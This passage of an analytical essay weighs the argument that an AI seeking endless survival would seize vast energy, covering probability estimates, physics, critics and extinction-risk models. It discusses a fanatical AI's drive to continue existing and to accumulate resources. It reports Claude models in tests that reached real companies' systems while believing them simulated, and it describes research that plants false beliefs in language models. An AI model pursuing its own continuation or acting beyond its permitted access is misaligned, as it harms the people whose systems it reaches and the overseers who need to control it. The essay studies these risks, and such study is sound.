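Even steps that look likely give a weak product. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%.

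Defenders reply that the steps are not independent. If an AI values theorems without any ceiling, steps 1 and 3 are both more likely. If dark energy fades, Dyson's scheme might work and more galaxies might stay within reach, which supports steps 2 and 5. If steps 1, 3 and 4 are either all true or all false, and so are steps 2 and 5, then the argument depends on only two independent 50% chances, and the chance that all five steps hold is 25%.

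Dependence between the steps can also lower the chance that they are all true. For example, an exception to the second law of thermodynamics would make step 2 true but step 4 probably false. If everything that could make step 2 true also made step 4 false, the chance of both being true would be zero, however likely each was on its own. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that the steps support one another.

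*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates AI risk in general by multiplying the probabilities of its premises, and lists ways this method can mislead. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. Splitting step 5 into two claims at 50% each would cut the 3% to 1.6%, even though the facts would be the same. But assumptions can go unstated in a short argument. Lučiūnas moves from a possible infinite outcome to a power-seeking AI in a few lines, which works only if the AI values that outcome and acts on a tiny chance of it.

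A more basic problem is that multiplying the odds of the physics estimates whether an AI will live for ever, not whether it will try. Step 2 is only the claim that endless survival *may* be possible. A prediction of what an AI will do should therefore multiply by the chance that the AI takes this possibility seriously, which could be close to 100% even if the chance of actually living for ever were one in a million.

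A chance of one in 32, or about 3%, would not be reassuring either. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points out that a doubtful premise lowers the risk from AI without removing it, and adds that this is not a Pascal's wager. A 3% chance is high enough to matter without any appeal to infinite value. The 50% figures are invented, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

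### What the well-tested laws rule out

A stronger objection compares endless survival to a perpetual motion machine. Engineers have tried for centuries to feed a machine's lost energy back into it, and they have always failed. The laws of thermodynamics explain why. Whole sciences rely on these laws, and no experiment has refuted them. On this view, the reply that "you can't be 100% certain" is a quibble, and nobody should plan around the hope that the second law is false.

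The objection is right about machines that recycle their own waste heat. The second law allows exceptions by chance, but they are too rare to be useful. The probability that random motion turns heat back into enough free energy to erase n bits is about one in 2ⁿ, which for 1,000 bits is about one in 10^301.

Dyson's scheme, by contrast, does not break the second law, because his thinker never recycles anything and entropy keeps rising for as long as it thinks. A cosmological constant would defeat the scheme, but cosmologists are still checking whether our universe has one. In the podcast episode *How Future Civilizations Could Change The Laws of Physics*, the physicist Adam Brown says that the universe's expansion seems to leave a finite amount of free energy and so to doom us to heat death. He adds that "none of this is settled physics" and that physicists have kept changing their minds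 about such things over the last century.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to work out how much doubt should remain after an argument that something is impossible. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

An argument that something is impossible shows only that it has zero probability if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

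Flaws in published papers are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. A later example is the mistake that Bennett and colleagues found in the aestivation paper, which Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, also co-wrote.

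They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. For the case against endless thought, the theory is thermodynamics, quantum theory and general relativity, and the model is a universe whose dark energy never changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 90% and the calculations 99.9%. The argument is then about 90% likely to be sound, and nearly all the doubt comes from the model. Suppose also that, if the argument fails, an AI has a 1 in 100 chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles. Its overall chance of endless survival is then about 1 in 1,000. If the model were certain, that chance would be about 1 in 50,000.

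The comparison with perpetual motion therefore applies to the routes that were already least likely, and does not address the main source of doubt. Critics have a stronger case when they combine separate arguments. Ord and colleagues note that two independent arguments are less likely to both fail than one is to fail alone. Neither Krauss and Starkman's objection that a finite computer has finitely many states nor the objection that matter decays depends on how dark energy behaves. Both rely on some of the same quantum theory, so they are not fully independent, but together they make endless thought much less likely than a measurement of dark energy alone could.

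The same formula applies to defenders who think an AI would almost certainly try to survive forever. They also have to allow for flaws in their argument, which lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a tiny one.

### Whether the claims are science

The science writer Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in computational cosmology, objects to how people present such visions. His 2025 book *More Everything Forever* is about technology billionaires, futurists and philosophers who promise space empires, digital immortality and endless growth. In Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), he calls their ideas "baseless fantasies" and says it is clear to anyone who knows the subjects that "they have no idea what they're talking about". One of the people he criticizes is William MacAskill, who co-wrote the proposal for risk-averse AIs described under step 3.

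Becker's warning about growth applies directly to step 5. According to Grossman's (2025) review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker argues that the exponential growth of computing power will end as all other exponential trends do, partly because of physics and limited resources. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculations support this conclusion. But growth can stop at a level far above anything people could survive, so this is a better argument against limitless growth than against the danger.

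Becker's suspicion about motives carries less weight. After his father died, the futurist Ray Kurzweil began exploring whether AI could recreate a human mind, and Becker sees fear behind much of the enthusiasm for living for ever. Wanting something to be true is a good reason to recheck the evidence, but it is not evidence that it is false. If people believe in endless life mainly because they dread death, though, an AI without that dread might never adopt the idea unless it copied the belief from human writing.

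A description of the book carried by the Social Science Research Council also lists the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity among the obsessions that distract from problems such as climate change. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, similarly calls AI with general abilities an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Whether such AI is possible is a separate question from whether thought can go on for ever, since a powerful and dangerous AI could exist even in a universe where it must eventually die.

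The investor Marc Andreessen, an AI optimist, goes further. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his view, claims that AI will destroy humanity are religious speculation because nobody can test or falsify them. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to be derailed by a bug or a blindly followed rule.

A version of that complaint applies to the argument from endless survival, since an AI that understood physics better than anyone might seem too clever to waste galaxies on a hopeless search. But a fanatical AI could do this without being wrong about physics or any other fact, even if people find its preference absurd.

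Andreessen is right that endless survival itself cannot be tested. An AI that had lasted a trillion years might still die later, and the death of one AI would not show that every other AI must die too.

The wider claim that AI could cause extinction is hard to test for other reasons. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true. Testing it directly would mean building a dangerous AI, so they ask what a theoretical model would need in order to evaluate it.

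Kovarik and colleagues hold that a model can help judge an argument only if it includes the features the argument depends on. For example, a model in which the Moon stands still can't help judge the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model of extinction risk must therefore allow people to die out and let the AI take almost anything apart. It can't treat "harm" as a ready-made label on an action, and it must give the AI some way around its restrictions, such as using other agents or copying itself. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, so they suggest that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

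The Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares is so simple that strategies in it can be proved optimal, but its agent has no rivals to manipulate and exists outside the world it acts on. A model of the real world would have to include rivals and make the agent part of the world, and nobody could solve such a model.

This is a weaker charge than Andreessen's, since a claim can be hard to test and still be true. Kovarik and colleagues hope that researchers can split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also aims to separate claims that researchers can investigate one at a time. The argument from endless survival divides well in this way, because astronomers can measure dark energy while AI researchers test whether a model gambles on tiny chances or respects a limit on resources.

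### What each step needs from physics

The steps differ greatly in how much physics they need. Some appear twice here because they combine a modest claim with a bolder one.

| Step | What it needs from physics | Standing | What is left if that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A reason to keep existing | Computers need energy and can do more work if they last longer | Established | No reason for the AI to protect itself |
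| 2. Endless thought on stored energy | Cooling without end, with memory and clocks that never fail for good | Disputed | A very long but finite life |
| 2. Endless survival by other routes | New universes, a steered collapse or exceptions to the second law | Speculative | A very long but finite life |
| 3. Endless life outweighs everything | Nothing, if the AI is fanatical | None needed | The step depends on the AI's goals |
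| 4. More energy makes a long life likelier | Defence and repair take energy | Established | A point at which the AI has enough |
| 4. More energy makes endless life likelier | A chance above zero that keeps rising with energy | Speculative | A longer finite life |
| 5. Plenty of energy to take | Machines can run on sunlight and starlight | Established | Competition for fuel on Earth |
| 5. A supply without end | Usable energy from the expansion or from empty space | Speculative | A large but finite supply |

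Step 1 and the modest versions of steps 4 and 5 rely on facts that engineers use every day. Step 3 is mainly about preferences, although the odds still matter to an AI with bounded utility. Critics are therefore wrong to say that every step depends on speculative physics.

The critics are right that every claim about something endless rests on unproven physics. Defenders sometimes support the bold version of step 4 with evidence that supports only the modest one. For example, they point out that deflecting asteroids takes energy, but this shows only that energy can extend a life.

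### Acting on a false belief

Defenders also reply that an AI acts on what it believes, so their argument would work even if endless survival were impossible. If an AI wrongly believed that a galaxy's worth of energy could let it live for ever, it would want that energy just as much as if the belief were true.

AI systems have already done damage while acting on false beliefs. In July 2026 Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the models did have access, and they treated the real companies' systems they reached as part of the exercise. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case and judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

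Researchers can also deliberately give a model false beliefs, including about physics. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

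Extra reasoning made almost no difference to such beliefs. Slocum and colleagues told another model to examine its knowledge critically and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, or several hundred words. A model that settled on an answer early in its reasoning rarely changed it.

False beliefs that clashed with basic knowledge were more fragile. The model that used the false law of gravity could still spot the error when asked to criticise a passage stating it. Claims about events after the model's training data ended were much harder to distinguish from real knowledge, because nothing the model had learned contradicted them. A claim that physics will one day allow endless life may be more like these claims, since it is also about the future.

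Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a small model to accept whatever claim they put in a marked place in its instructions. Before training, it treated new false claims as its own knowledge 9% of the time on simple questions. After training on documents about ten thousand other false claims, it did so 86% of the time. In one case it invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. It gave up the false claims more easily when users challenged it, especially claims that contradicted well-known facts.

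These experiments support the reply only in part. They show that a model can act on false physics after researchers have worked hard to make it do so, but not that an AI would come to believe in endless survival by itself. An AI could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that thought must end when it need not. Defenders have to explain why the error would lead the AI to take more energy.

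Critics also answer that a better-informed AI might give up the hope sooner than people do. Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that an AI with almost any goal has an incentive to build a better model of the world. A theorem-proving AI has a reason to get the physics right, because it can't use energy for proofs if it wastes that energy on an impossible escape. It also need not find the prospect of death painful, so it has no reason to comfort itself with a false hope.

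Tegmark imagines an AI whose designers tell it to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it learns enough about people to conclude that souls don't exist, which makes its goal meaningless. An AI whose goal was endless existence could lose its goal in a similar way if it became convinced that nothing can exist for ever.

The discovery would change less for the theorem-prover. It would stop searching for an escape but keep gathering energy for a finite number of proofs, so it could still seek the Sun's energy despite the critics' answer.

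How far the answer applies also depends on what counts as giving up the hope of endless survival. The experiments with longer reasoning suggest that present models do not reliably correct false beliefs just by thinking. A more capable AI could run experiments and compare theories, which would probably help it correct them. But no evidence could reduce the chance of endless survival to zero, so a fanatical AI would keep pursuing it.

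The experiments also suggest a possible remedy, which is to train an AI to believe that endless survival is impossible. This would work on a fanatical AI only if it were completely certain, and no experiment has produced that certainty. The AI might also discover that its designers had misled it.

### Paying to find out

An AI that was unsure of the physics would have a reason to investigate it, and defenders of the argument point out that investigating also takes resources. How much the AI would use depends on how much it values an answer.

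Say that an escape project would cost the AI c in utility and bring it g if endless survival turned out to be possible, which has probability p. With a definite answer, the AI starts the project only if it will work. Without one, it either gambles on the project or leaves it alone. The value of the answer is the difference:

V = p(g − c) − max(0, pg − c)

The AI from step 3 expects to live a billion years and can gain at most 0.01 by living for ever. Suppose the project would lose it 0.001. If p is one in a million, a definite answer is worth 9 × 10^-9, and the AI would give up at most about 200 years of its life for it. The answer is worth most when p is 10%, where the AI is undecided about the project and would give up about 19 million years for the answer. If p is 50%, the answer is worth less than at 10%, because the AI would start the project anyway.

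So an AI with bounded utility might do a great deal of research, but it would not spend everything on it. Critics can add that the early stages take few resources. The Rubin Observatory, which uses a negligible share of the world's energy, may settle whether dark energy has been changing. The vast accelerators that Turchin discusses would make sense only if research that needed fewer resources had left the question open.

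A fanatical AI would have no such stopping point. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that an escape route exists, and that each research project would have a 10% chance of finding the route if there were one. After 100 failures, the chance that a route exists falls to about one in 3.7 million. After 200, it is about one in 140 billion. The chance never reaches zero, so the AI keeps looking as long as another project could raise its chance of endless life at all.

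Some of this research would be worth doing even for an AI with no hope of living forever. Turchin argues that studying how the universe might end would help to avoid dangers such as accidentally setting off false vacuum decay.
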